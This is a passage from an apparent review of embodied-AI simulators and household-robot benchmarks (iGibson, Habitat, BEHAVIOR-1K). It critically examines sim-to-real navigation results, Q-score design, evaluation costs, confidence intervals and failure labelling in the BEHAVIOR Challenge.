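In *iGibson 1.0*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2020) simulated everything with forces. They rebuilt 15 scanned homes with 108 rooms in total. Annotators drew a labelled box around each piece of furniture in a scan, and a 3D model of the same kind and size replaced it, preserving the real layout. Masses came from Amazon product listings, and friction values from each object's material. The robot sends continuous motor commands rather than using action primitives, and the Bullet physics engine computes the result, with four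 physics updates for every image. A full step took about ten milliseconds on average, more than half of it spent on physics.

Shen and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot in one of the simulated apartments and in the real apartment it copies. The robot navigated with a laser scanner and had trained only in simulation. It reached its goal in 33% of simulated runs and 24% of real ones, and it mostly failed on the same routes in both. This overlap suggests that the failures had similar causes, which the similar success rates alone would not show.

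*iGibson 2.0* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) gave objects a temperature, levels of wetness and cleanliness, and on/off and sliced states, all governed by simple rules. Meat near a lit stove warms towards the stove's temperature at a set rate, and the simulator records the highest temperature the meat reaches. The meat counts as cooked if that maximum is between a cooking threshold and a burning threshold, so burnt food fails the check, unlike in BEHAVIOR-1K's bacon activity. A peach splits into two ready-made halves when a knife blade presses on it with enough force. With an idle robot, iGibson 2.0 averaged 125 steps per second, slightly faster than its predecessor, because Li and colleagues had sped up other parts of the simulator. BEHAVIOR-1K later simulated chores in much more detail, but took a lot of computing time.

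Physics is only one reason for differences in speed. In *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*, Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023) ran the same computer-generated homes in AI2-THOR and Habitat, with an agent that only moved around. A single process produced 240 images per second in AI2-THOR and about 2,500 in Habitat, even though the AI2-THOR figures came from better graphics cards. Differences in speed between simulators therefore also reflect how efficiently their developers wrote them. *BEHAVIOR in Habitat 2.0* (2022) made it easier to compare simulators on the same tasks by bringing some of iGibson's household activities to Habitat. It included only activities that depend on where objects are, not on states such as temperature.

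### Training walking robots with and without physics

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, trained four-legged robots to walk to a given point in an unfamiliar building. The robot has a depth camera and always knows where the goal lies relative to its own position. Once a second, the policy outputs a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning speed. The experiment compares two ways of turning these speeds into movement:

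- **Kinematic simulation:** The simulator calculates where the robot would be after one second at these speeds and places it there. If the robot would collide with something at the new position, it stays where it was.
- **Dynamic simulation:** A walking controller converts the speeds into torques for the leg joints 240 times a second, and the robot can drift, stumble or fall.

Truong and colleagues trained navigation policies in both Habitat and iGibson, some with simple physics and some with detailed physics, for three robots: Unitree's A1 and AlienGo, and Boston Dynamics' larger Spot. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which gave 36 policies. Each policy took three days to train on eight graphics cards. They tested the policies with both kinds of physics in both simulators, using 1,100 episodes in 110 scanned buildings.

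The kinematic policies did better even in dynamic tests, which were not part of their training. In these tests, A1 policies trained in iGibson succeeded in 62.1% of episodes after kinematic training and 24.2% after dynamic training. Dynamic policies also transferred poorly between simulators, while the success rates of kinematic policies fell little. A1 policies trained dynamically in Habitat succeeded in 49.8% of dynamic episodes there but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use Bullet.

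The team then tested the policies on a real Spot in an office building lobby, which they had also scanned for simulated tests. They ran three policies of each type on the same five routes, which averaged ten metres, giving 15 runs per type. Spot's own walking controller, whose design is not public, carried out the policies' commands. The last row of the table shows a kinematic policy trained with random movement errors modelled on 6,000 measurements from the real Spot.

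| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real Spot | Commands per run | Times within 20 cm of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, Habitat | 60% | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| Dynamic, iGibson | 20% | 67% | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Kinematic, Habitat | 93% | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Kinematic with measured errors | 80% | 100% | 22.7 | 2.8 |

All 15 runs succeeded, but that is compatible with a true success rate of around 80%, and all the runs took place in one lobby. Even so, the advantage over the dynamic policies is large, particularly in the number of commands and near-collisions.

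### More experience or wrong physics?

Truong and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that kinematic simulation is faster, so the robot gets more practice in the same time. In a separate comparison with the A1 in Habitat, the kinematic policy trained for 500 million steps in three days and the dynamic policy for 50 million in seven days, so the kinematic policy got about 23 times as much experience per day. It scored 12 points higher under dynamic testing. The second explanation is overfitting. A dynamic policy may learn behaviors that suit one simulator's imperfect physics and fail elsewhere.

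The experiment can't properly separate these explanations, because the kinematic policies had both more practice and no physics to overfit to. A fair test would compare the dynamic policy with a kinematic policy stopped at 50 million steps. If the kinematic policy still did better, extra practice couldn't be the reason. Truong and colleagues discuss the results in terms of training time and give no such comparison. Training a dynamic policy for 500 million steps instead would have taken 70 days at the speed they measured.

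They also state that both policies in this comparison had trained "to convergence", meaning until they stopped improving. If that is right, more training would have improved the dynamic policy little. This weakens the explanation they emphasise most but doesn't rule it out, since learning can stall and then resume.

To support the overfitting explanation, the researchers measured how much worse policies trained with dynamic simulation in Habitat did in iGibson's dynamic simulation. The table shows the loss in percentage points at three stages of training.

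| Robot | 12 million steps | 25 million steps | 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 7.8 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| AlienGo | 5.7 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Spot | 14.0 | 21.6 | 15.6 |

Every policy did worse in iGibson than in Habitat, and Truong and colleagues interpret the widening gap as overfitting. But the gap narrowed once for AlienGo and once for Spot. One would also expect the gap to widen if success in Habitat was simply rising, because a policy that succeeds in 10% of episodes there can't lose more than 10 percentage points. The share of successes lost would be a better measure.

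Results from the real Spot are evidence against overfitting in one case. The policies trained dynamically in iGibson succeeded in 20% of simulated runs and 67% of real ones, whereas a policy overfitted to iGibson should do best in iGibson. A more likely explanation for the gap is that the simulated legs followed commands badly and the real legs followed them well.

The walking controller is a third possible explanation for the result. Truong and colleagues trained the dynamic policies with a simple controller that followed commands rather poorly on some of the robots, so dynamic training combined detailed physics with a poor controller. For most tests, including the main ones, they switched to a more accurate controller that was too slow for training. When they repeated the iGibson tests with the training controller, kinematic policies still won in every case but one. AlienGo policies trained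 in Habitat, for example, succeeded in 68.9% of episodes after kinematic training and 45.4% after dynamic training. The exception was the A1 policy trained kinematically in iGibson, which had won by 62.1% to 24.2% with the more accurate controller. That 38-point gap therefore seems to depend heavily on the choice of controller.

The dynamic policies do seem to have learned some behaviour that didn't suit the real robot. On the real Spot, they usually commanded low speeds. At Spot's speed limit in the experiment, a ten-metre route takes 20 seconds, but the policies trained in Habitat issued an average of 108 one-second commands per run. Truong and colleagues point out that fast walking was unstable in simulation but not on the real robot, so low speeds were useful only in training. The same policies also tended to get stuck near obstacles, which they attribute to lack of practice. Both explanations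 are probably partly right, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Simple physics fitted to a real robot

These results date from 2022, and training has since become much faster. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EIDA*, trained navigation policies in about five minutes on one graphics card, using a two-dimensional simulator and a laser scanner in place of a camera. They recorded how a real robot responds to speed commands, then used the recordings to fit a small neural network that predicts how far the robot moves and turns in each tenth of a second, and a second model that predicts the speed the robot's sensors report. The simulator computes no joint torques or contact forces.

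A real Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, reached its goal without a collision in all 20 trials after this training. With a policy trained on the simulator's standard motion model, it succeeded in 4 of 20. In a separate physics-based simulator with 100 obstacle courses, a wheeled robot succeeded 81% of the time with the fitted models and 71% without them. The better policies also received a short history of speed readings, which may explain part of the improvement.

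Qian and colleagues did not train a policy with detailed physics, so their study doesn't repeat the 2022 comparison. It does show that leaving out physics doesn't guarantee success, since the policy that failed in 16 of 20 trials had also trained in a very simple simulator. Success seems to depend on whether the simulator roughly matches the robot's real response to commands. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) combines both kinds of simulator. A policy first learns in an idealised one, and its movements then guide training in a second simulator tuned to match the real robot.

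### Finding the cause of a navigation failure

Truong and colleagues compared ways of training robots to navigate. If kinematic training produces better robots with the same amount of computing, that is a reason to train with simple physics. It doesn't follow that laboratories should also test with simple physics, or that scores from a simple simulator make it easier to tell why an agent failed. A laboratory can train in one kind of simulation and test in the other, as this team did.

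Their tests are more useful for diagnosis than their training comparison. Running the same policy first with kinematic and then with dynamic simulation shows how much success is lost when a body has to carry out the commands. This is the same idea as giving FILM the true depth of every pixel. Changing the physics during training can't isolate this loss because it also changes the policy. The iGibson-trained policies on Spot show that a single test can be misleading. Their 20% success rate in simulation, taken alone, might have suggested that they could not navigate a lobby.

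Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, applied this kind of test to agents that follow written route directions. They ran models developed for Habitat's idealised movement on simulated humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots with full physics. The models lost 34% of their previous success. Wang and colleagues also recorded how often a robot fell over or got stuck, which helps separate physical failures from navigation errors. Part of the loss, however, was related to vision. Results varied between robots mainly because their cameras sat at different heights, a problem an idealised agent doesn't have.

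Detailed physics also exposed holes in the floors of the scanned buildings. These holes don't affect an agent that the simulator places directly at its next position, but a legged robot can step into one and get stuck. Volunteers helped repair the holes by hand before the tests, and Wang and colleagues removed all routes with stairs because their walking controllers couldn't climb them reliably. Otherwise, failures caused by faulty scans and weak controllers would have been counted against the navigation models.

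*HumanoidVLN* (2026) simulates four humanoid robots and offers two interchangeable path-following controllers. A researcher can swap either the controller or the navigation model while keeping the other fixed. If Truong and colleagues had been able to swap controllers in training, they could have checked how much of their result was due to a poor controller.

### Why grasping is different

The success of kinematic training on Spot depends on Boston Dynamics' walking controller. Truong and colleagues found that with this controller, the robot's actual movements typically differed from the commanded ones by about 10 centimetres forwards or backwards and 14 centimetres sideways. These errors hardly matter when the robot only has to stop within 42.5 centimetres of a point and can correct its course every second. But a gripper that is 10 centimetres off misses a cup or knocks it over, and the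 robot may notice the error too late to correct it.

Truong and colleagues exclude dexterous manipulation from their conclusion. They do include picking up, placing, opening and closing among the tasks that researchers can reduce to high-level actions. That works only if something can carry out those actions reliably, and an experiment by Li and colleagues in iGibson 2.0 suggests how much this assumption can hide. They trained a simulated Fetch robot on five short tasks, first with a hand that sticks to any object it touches and then with a gripper that has to hold objects by friction:

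| Task | Sticky hand | Friction |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a book | 100% | about 25% |
| Soak a towel | 100% | about 25% |
| Clean a stained shelf | 100% | 0% |
| Cook meat | 100% | 0% |
| Slice fruit | 0% | 0% |

The comparison changed more than the physics, since the robot also had to learn when to close its gripper and Li and colleagues adjusted its training rewards. Still, it is fairly clear that grasping was the problem, because the robot learned to bring its gripper to the right object but then struggled to pick it up. A test with the sticky hand can show whether a robot has learned that meat belongs on the stove, but not whether it can get the meat there. The robot failed the slicing task even with the sticky hand because it couldn't align the blade with the fruit.

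A detailed grasping test is also harder to interpret than a detailed walking test, because a failure may come from the simulator's contact physics, as later happened with RoboTwin, rather than from the policy or the controller.

### Realistic homes or many homes

Truong and colleagues varied the physics without changing the buildings. Khanna and colleagues instead kept the physics fixed and varied the buildings, to test whether a few realistic homes train agents better than thousands of simpler ones. Their agents moved in idealised steps of 25 centimetres and had to find a bed, chair, sofa, television, plant or toilet.

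The realistic homes came from an interior-design website, where most of the layouts recreate real houses. The simpler ones came from ProcTHOR, a program that generates homes. Khanna and colleagues trained agents on each set and tested them, without further training, in scans of real homes. An agent trained in 122 realistic homes found its target in 19.2% of episodes, compared with 12.5% for one trained in 10,000 generated homes. To rule out size as the explanation, they also trained an agent in 122 generated homes with similar floor space, and it succeeded in 9.3% of episodes. Compared with that result, using 10,000 generated homes added about three points, while using realistic homes of similar size added about ten.

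This comparison is better controlled than the one between ALFRED and ReALFRED, where size and appearance changed together, but it still doesn't show which aspect of realism helped. Images from the realistic homes look more like those from the scans than images from the generated homes do. The realistic homes also contain more objects, 330 on average compared with 75, and draw on a far larger collection of object models. Their objects are arranged more as they are in real homes, with similar things near each other. Placing ProcTHOR's objects in the realistic layouts would be one way to separate arrangement from appearance.

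The finding doesn't contradict Truong and colleagues, because a home can look realistic while the robot moves through it without physics. However, Khanna and colleagues tested only one type of agent, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to turn images directly into actions, and they used no real robots. The advantage also disappeared after additional training in scanned homes, when agents that had started in realistic homes and those that had started in generated homes both succeeded about 48% of the time.

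An agent of the same design that trained only in the scanned homes also reached 48%, so most of the gap between 12.5% and 48% must come from the training homes rather than the agent's design. The remaining 52% failure rate needs another explanation, because replacing one set of training homes with another won't account for it.

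## BEHAVIOR-1K: the cost of simulating realistic chores

The navigation tests in Habitat and iGibson end when a robot reaches a place or an object. In BEHAVIOR, a robot has to finish a whole chore, and the simulator has to compute what the chore does to the home. This makes every episode slow and computationally demanding, which limits how many episodes researchers can run and how much they can learn from a score.

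### From 100 chores to 1,000

*BEHAVIOR* takes its 100 activities from the American Time Use Survey, a government record of how people in the US spend their days. The activities are meant to be realistic, diverse and complex. They should pose the same difficulties as real chores, so that scores are informative about performance in an actual home. Varied homes, objects and starting positions force an agent to learn skills that generalise. The activities are complex because real chores are long. They involve 10.5 objects on average, and people took from less than two minutes to more than eleven to do them in virtual reality. *BEHAVIOR* leaves out activities that iGibson 2.0 could not simulate well, including outdoor work and chores that depend heavily on liquids or cloth.

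*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) began with a survey of what people wanted robots to do. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 1,461 workers rated about 2,000 activities taken from time-use surveys and the how-to website WikiHow, with fifty ratings per activity. Scrubbing the bathroom floor came out near the top and playing games near the bottom. The benchmark consists of the 909 highest-rated activities and 91 from the original, smaller set. The respondents were more often white, male and non-disabled than the US population.

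Many of the popular chores need water or cloth. Li and colleagues estimate that more than half of the 1,000 activities could not be simulated without liquids, cloth and other deformable objects, and that Habitat 2.0 could support only 23%. They therefore built a new simulator, OmniGibson, on Nvidia's Omniverse platform and its PhysX 5 physics engine. They also increased the number of scenes from 15 to 50, adding restaurants, offices and shops, and the number of object models from 1,217 to 9,318.

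This is a good argument for physical realism, since a benchmark without water must leave out much of what people want done. But OmniGibson replaces a lot of physics with rules. Dough turns into a pie when the oven is hot enough, and fruit and ice in a running blender become a smoothie. Rust comes off if the robot rubs it with emery paper or a whetstone. The robot still has to bring the right things together, but the simulator doesn't compute how they mix or bake.

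### One chore and its Q-score

Each activity has a definition in the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language (BDDL), a notation based on formal logic. Annotators who needed no programming experience wrote the definitions by assembling blocks on a screen. A definition lists the objects, the starting conditions and the goal predicates. The one below is for packing a lunch, with shortened labels and simplified syntax:

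```
objects:  hamburger, apple, water, basket,
          refrigerator, countertop, shelf

start:    (inside hamburger refrigerator)
          (inside apple refrigerator)
          (ontop water countertop)
          (ontop basket countertop)

goal:     (inside hamburger basket)
          (inside apple basket)
          (inside water basket)
          (ontop basket countertop)
```

The simulator chooses positions that satisfy the starting conditions, so one definition can produce any number of different episodes. The goal describes only the final state, so the robot may pack the items in any order. The simulator checks each predicate with a physical test. In OmniGibson, the hamburger counts as inside the basket if two perpendicular lines through its centre of mass each hit the basket in both directions.

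The Q-score is the fraction of goal predicates satisfied at the end of an episode. If there are several ways to meet the goal, the score uses whichever way the robot has come closest to completing:

Q = max over all ways i of (satisfied predicates in i) / (all predicates in i)

Packing this lunch has only one such way, with four predicates:

| Final state | Q-score |
|---|---|
| Empty basket knocked onto the floor | 0/4 = 0 |
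| Robot never moved | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Hamburger and apple packed, water left out | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Everything packed, basket left on the floor | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Everything packed, basket on the counter | 4/4 = 1 |

Two of these robots score 0.75 for different reasons. One left out an item, and the other packed everything but left the basket in the wrong place. A list of the failed predicates would distinguish these failures. Producing it would add almost no computation, because checking the goal in iGibson 2.0 took only 0.4 to 0.6 milliseconds per step.

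An idle robot scores 0.25 because the basket starts on the counter. In another activity, a robot has to put two sausages on one tray and two cherries on the other, and either tray can hold the sausages. Four predicates require each item to be on its own tray, and four more require it to be off the other one. All the food starts in the oven or refrigerator, so the second four predicates are already true and an idle robot scores 0.5. If the robot puts both sausages on the second tray, six of the eight predicates hold for the arrangement with sausages there, and two hold for the reverse. The Q-score uses the higher fraction, so the robot scores 0.75. These figures come from applying the published definition literally. They make a Q-score hard to interpret without knowing what an idle robot would score.

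Partial credit also depends on how an annotator described the chore. The goals in the original 100 activities have between one and 25 predicates. When a goal has only one predicate, the Q-score equals the success rate.

### Motor commands and action primitives

The first experiments in *BEHAVIOR* used its 12 simplest activities. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to send motor commands satisfied no goal predicates in any of them. The researchers then removed difficulties one at a time. When the robot started one second before the end of a successful human demonstration, a few policies could complete the activity, but none could when it started ten seconds before the end. Giving the motor-command policy the exact positions of the relevant objects didn't help.

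Policies that chose action primitives made progress in only one activity, or in five when they were also given the objects' positions. Performance improved most when the primitives took effect without simulated motion or contact. The policies then completed a large part of most activities, and when they were also given exact positions, they reliably finished two.

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison in OmniGibson with three activities: storing two pumpkins in a drawer, throwing two bottles and two cups into a bin, and wiping a table with a wet cloth. In the simplified version, the robot jumps to the final pose of each movement if that pose is feasible, and an object attaches to the gripper once all the fingers touch it. The last two rows of the table give results for the policy from the second row under more realistic conditions.

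| Policy and test conditions | Store decorations | Collect trash | Clean table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor commands | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Primitives, simplified | 48% | 42% | 77% |
| Primitives with a short memory, simplified | 55% | 63% | 88% |
| Primitives, full motion | 46% | 36% | 73% |
| Primitives, full motion and physical grasping | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two kinds of policy used different learning algorithms and had very different amounts of practice, so the zeros in the first row don't establish that motor control makes these chores impossible for current methods. Both trained for 30,000 steps and received a reward only for satisfying part of the goal. Cleaning the table takes six primitives, so 30,000 steps allow up to 5,000 complete attempts. With motor commands, an attempt takes hundreds or thousands of steps, which leaves roughly 30 to 300 attempts. A robot that moves its joints almost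 at random is unlikely to put a bottle in a bin in so few attempts, and without a reward it has nothing to learn from. Truong and colleagues gave even their slowest navigation policies 50 million steps.

Newer policies solve some of these chores with motor commands after learning from human demonstrations. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA normally turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, but theirs receives a task label instead of the instruction. It averaged a Q-score of 0.39 across 100 activities.

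The last two rows of the table are better evidence about realism because the policy stays the same. Simulating the full motion lowered the success rate by two to six percentage points, while physical grasping reduced it to zero. The 2021 experiments changed motion and contact together, so they couldn't show which mattered more. The zeros probably reflect the "pick" primitive more than the policy. The primitive moves the gripper straight down onto an object and closes it, and Li and colleagues describe a version that can physically grasp arbitrary objects as an open research problem. A laboratory that saw only the zeros would not know that the same policy could choose a correct sequence of actions in 42% to 77% of episodes.

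The simplified test also revealed a weakness in planning. Remembering the last three observations raised success at collecting trash by 21 points. When the robot faces the bin, its camera image doesn't show which places it has already cleared. With physical grasping turned on, the robot would probably have scored zero with or without memory, hiding the benefit.

### A trial in a real apartment

Li and colleagues also tested the trash-collecting task with a two-armed, wheeled Tiago robot in a mock studio apartment and in a simulated copy of it. They built the copy by scanning the apartment with a phone and replacing the scanned furniture with models from their dataset. The trained policy succeeded in about 40% of 50 runs in simulation but failed all 26 runs in the real apartment. When a person chose the primitives instead, the real robot succeeded in about 22% of 27 runs.

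The person served as an oracle planner, so the 22% measures how often the rest of the system worked. Grasping caused around 40% of the failures on the real robot, whether the person or the policy did the planning. It caused none in simulation, where objects attached to the gripper. Some other failures began with small navigation errors that left the robot too far from an object to pick it up. The simulation assumed perfect positioning, so it couldn't reproduce these failures either.

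The policy chose the wrong primitive in 44% of its real-world failures. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences between simulated and real images. The real camera handled strong contrasts between light and dark poorly, and the simulated tables had a different wood grain and reflected light differently. These differences may well have hurt the policy, but wrong choices also caused most of its failures in simulation, where at least 30% of all runs failed this way. Some of the 44% would probably have occurred even with perfect images.

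The zero is not strong evidence of a visual problem either. If the policy had chosen actions as well in the real apartment as in simulation, and its choices and their execution were independent, its expected success rate would be about 0.40 × 0.22 ≈ 9%, or two to three successes in 26 runs. There would still be about a one in eleven chance of no successes. The expected rate should be somewhat higher, which makes zero less likely, because some of the simulated failures were not the policy's fault. A more direct test would be to show the policy simulated images while the real robot carried out its choices.

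### What an evaluation costs

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition, tests each activity with ten public episodes. In *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) estimated that the 500 episodes of the 2025 edition would take about ten days on one machine, or 29 minutes per episode. They rented up to 20 machines and finished in under two days. High memory use and a memory leak made it impractical to run many simulators on one machine. They also had to rerun episodes when the simulator crashed.

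By 2026, a larger team around Larchenko had made evaluation much faster. A simulator took six to nine minutes to start, so the team kept it running and restored a saved scene before each episode, which took about ten seconds. Over 1,000 episodes, this saves roughly 120 hours of startup time. Restoring the scene also keeps the episodes independent.

The team ran six simulators on each graphics card. Each simulator ran about 5.5 steps per second, and one second of simulated time takes 30 steps. An episode that reaches the average time limit of just under nine simulated minutes therefore takes about 48 minutes of real time. The six simulators combined ran slightly faster than real time. A full evaluation of 1,000 episodes took about 20 hours on eight machines and cost about $300.

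The table applies these rates to the earlier sample-size example, which needed about 3,300 episodes per agent when execution succeeded 30% of the time and about 200 when it always succeeded.

| Episodes per agent | One machine, 2025 | One machine, 2026 | Eight machines, 2026 | Cost, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 days | 32 hours | 4 hours | $60 |
| 3,300 | 66 days | 22 days | 66 hours | $1,000 |

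Comparing two agents doubles every figure. A well-funded laboratory can afford one such comparison, but not one for every small change to its model. The two years are not strictly comparable because the time limit fell from twice the average human time to one and a half times.

For some agents, the model now costs more to run than the simulator. Larchenko and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra to control the robot in 14 of the activities. The simulation pauses while the model generates a response, and a typical episode took 0.63 hours and cost tens of dollars in model fees. At that speed, 3,300 episodes run one after another would take 87 days. At $20 each, they would cost $66,000, and a faster simulator would hardly reduce the total. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites another GPT-6 Astra system that needed more than 400 minutes per activity, including preparation.

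### Is rendering the bottleneck?

OmniGibson's realistic images are an obvious possible reason for its low speed. The renderer traces the paths of light rays, and 60 survey participants ranked its images as clearly more realistic than those of four other simulators. Li and colleagues present the low speed as a trade-off for this realism. They report around 60 frames per second in a house with about 60 objects, compared with around 100 in iGibson 2.0.

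Their own measurements show a larger cost elsewhere. They switched off features one after another while the robot stood still, with small images of 128 × 128 pixels:

| Features switched off | Home with 81 objects | Home with 621 objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 steps/s (42 ms each) | 11 steps/s (91 ms) |
| Liquids and cloth | 58 steps/s (17 ms) | 26 steps/s (38 ms) |
| Object states as well | 77 steps/s (13 ms) | 55 steps/s (18 ms) |
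| Robot as well | 90 steps/s (11 ms) | 60 steps/s (17 ms) |

Liquids and cloth account for more than half the time of each step in both homes. The 11 milliseconds left at the end in the smaller home include rendering and the physics of rigid objects, so rendering takes at most about a quarter of the full step, unless drawing the liquids and cloth accounts for a large part of the time they add. In iGibson 2.0, which had no liquids or cloth, rendering took about a third of each step when the physics ran at its highest precision.

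Larger images could change this, and the 2026 team tested them. Its policy shrinks every camera image to 224 × 224 pixels, so the team tried rendering at that size instead of the official resolution, which saved 15% of the time. The policy succeeded in 28 of 50 episodes, compared with 30 of 50 at the official resolution. This difference could easily be chance. The uncertainty would be about 19 percentage points either way if the two sets of episodes were independent, though it may be smaller because both used the same 50 starting states. A large loss is unlikely in any case, since the policy receives images of the same size at both resolutions. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether realistic lighting and textures matter.

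Larchenko and colleagues found that the processor (CPU), not the graphics card, limited the speed of the simulation. On a 12-core workstation, capping each simulator's processor threads and turning off an unneeded display cut a 20-episode evaluation from 58 minutes to 34. The official program for running several episodes at once wasted almost half of its steps waiting for the slowest episode to finish. Some of the evaluation time therefore depends on software engineering, as it did when Khanna and colleagues compared AI2-THOR with Habitat. Lowering the resolution cut graphics memory from about 15 gigabytes per simulator to 3, so cheaper cards can be used.

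A 15% saving would cut the running time for the 3,300 episodes from 22 machine-days to about 19. Raising execution success from 30% to 100% would cut it to just over one machine-day, because fewer episodes would be needed.

### What ten episodes can show

As in RoboLab, ten episodes per activity say little about any single activity. Suppose a robot succeeds in three of them. The Wilson interval, a standard estimate of uncertainty that works for small samples, gives the range of plausible success rates, with p for the observed rate, n for the number of episodes and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

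[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a robot succeeds in three of ten episodes of an activity, the range for its true success rate is about 11% to 60%. A second robot that succeeds six times has a range of 31% to 83%, which overlaps widely with the first. A robot that fails all ten episodes could still have a true success rate of up to 28%. Narrowing the range to ten percentage points either side of 30% takes about 80 episodes. Running that many for each of the 100 activities would take eight machines a week and cost about $2,400 at the 2026 rates.

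The average over all activities is much more reliable than the scores for individual activities. He et al. evaluated their system three times on the same 1,000 episodes. The Q-score averaged 0.613 with a standard deviation of 0.008, and the success rate averaged 40.9% with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. One full evaluation is therefore enough to detect a moderate overall improvement, but not to tell reliably which activities improved.

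He and colleagues also picked the best result for each episode from all their past evaluations, which raised the success rate from 40.9% to 79.5%. They call this an optimistic upper bound. Picking the best result can raise a score substantially even if the robot hasn't improved. If every episode had the same 40.9% chance of success, the best of three independent attempts would succeed 79% of the time. Real episodes differ in difficulty, so reaching that figure by luck alone would take more attempts. Some of the increase may also come from real differences in performance, because the past evaluations covered different configurations of the system.

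## The BEHAVIOR Challenges: finding out why robots failed

In the annual BEHAVIOR Challenge, outside teams enter robot policies for chores from BEHAVIOR-1K. The winning Q-score was 26% in 2025 and 68% in 2026. To explain the failures, researchers have watched recordings and named what went wrong. They have also changed parts of a system to see whether the robot then succeeds, which is better evidence about causes if only one thing changes at a time.

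### Results in 2025 and 2026

In both years, teams controlled a simulated Galaxea R1Pro, a robot with a wheeled base, a bending torso, two arms, and cameras on its head and wrists. The 2025 competition had 50 chores and supplied 10,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by operating the robot remotely. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) home page, the second edition had 100 chores, seven homes, and 20,000 demonstrations. It kept the 50 earlier chores but gave robots less time for them.

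The organisers test the leading entries on hidden starting states. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) gives the first year's scores, and He and colleagues, the 2026 runners-up, list the official results for the second year.

| Year | Team | Q-score, hidden tests | Success rate, hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Robot Learning Collective | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2025 | Comet (Nvidia) | 0.251 | 11.4% |
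| 2025 | SimpleAI Robot | 0.159 | 10.8% |
| 2026 | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026 | IF1001 (He and colleagues) | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026 | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 2026 | Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| 2026 | Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| 2026 | XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% |

The top two teams in 2025 were less than one percentage point apart, too close to say whose policy was better. The improvement between the years is much larger, and easier new chores don't explain it. On the 50 chores from 2025, He and colleagues' system had a Q-score of 0.588 in their own tests, more than twice the earlier winner's.

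Scores on the public starting states can be misleading. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the work of the teams that placed fourth and fifth that year. On the public states, their basic policy scored 0.604, and a system that also diagnosed and corrected failed actions scored 0.641. On the hidden states, their two entries scored 0.495 and 0.498. The entries may have differed from the published versions, but if they were the same, correction added only 0.003 on the hidden states, compared with 0.037 on the public ones. He and colleagues' system scored about the same on both sets. One way to inflate a public score is to run the same episodes repeatedly and submit the best attempts, which the rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbid.

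### Labelling failures from video

Larchenko's team, the Robot Learning Collective, won in 2025 and then labelled failed episodes from 15 of the 50 chores using 13 categories. They attributed about a third of the failures to "dexterity", meaning that the robot could not reliably pick up or release things. They also kept an "unknown" category for failures they could not explain.

*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the same winning policy. Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings, ten for each of the 50 chores, and noted what went wrong with each sub-goal. The researchers then grouped the errors into ten categories, and failed grasps were the most common.

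Both teams found that robots often fail while handling objects. Their other results are hard to compare because their failure categories only partly overlap. The table matches the categories by their published definitions.

| Larchenko and colleagues | Closest match in Rasouli and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Dexterity | Grasp failure, placement failure, some object handling and skill failures |
| Order (wrong sequence, or finishing too early) | Execution order confusion, some abrupt terminations |
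| Confusion (odd behaviour in unfamiliar states) | Possibly task confusion |
| Navigation, robot stuck | Navigation failure, collision |
| Robot fell, search, reachability, camera visibility | None |
| Unknown | None |
| None | Semantic confusion (mixing up objects) |

The two schemes would label some failures quite differently. When the policy confused two chores and drove to the wrong place, Larchenko and colleagues counted this as a navigation failure. Rasouli and colleagues use the label "task confusion" for a robot that carried a shoe into the kitchen and put it in the fridge. If the robot can't see an object on the floor because its head camera points too high, Larchenko and colleagues have a camera category for the failure, whereas Rasouli and colleagues would probably record a failed grasp or a navigation failure.

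The teams also counted differently. Larchenko and colleagues report shares of the labelled failures. In their main chart, Rasouli and colleagues count each type of error at most once per chore, so a chore where the robot missed one grasp in ten episodes counts as much as one where it missed a grasp in all ten. The chart therefore shows how many chores an error affects, but little about how often it occurs. When they counted every occurrence, mistakes in the order of steps rose above collisions in the ranking and almost matched failed placements.

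Neither study measured whether different people would give the same label. Rasouli and colleagues divided the recordings among their experts and report no overlap, so a difference between two chores could partly reflect which expert labeled each one. Measuring agreement doesn't take much work. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers labeled the same 30 failures of a different robot system, and all three agreed on 26. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

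The method probably contributed to that high figure. The reviewers could consult the robot's plans and the simulator's record of where every object was, and they followed a written rule for choosing among several errors. Three runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had also proposed labels for the reviewers to check. If all three reviewers saw the same proposals, that would have raised their agreement.

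### From symptoms to causes

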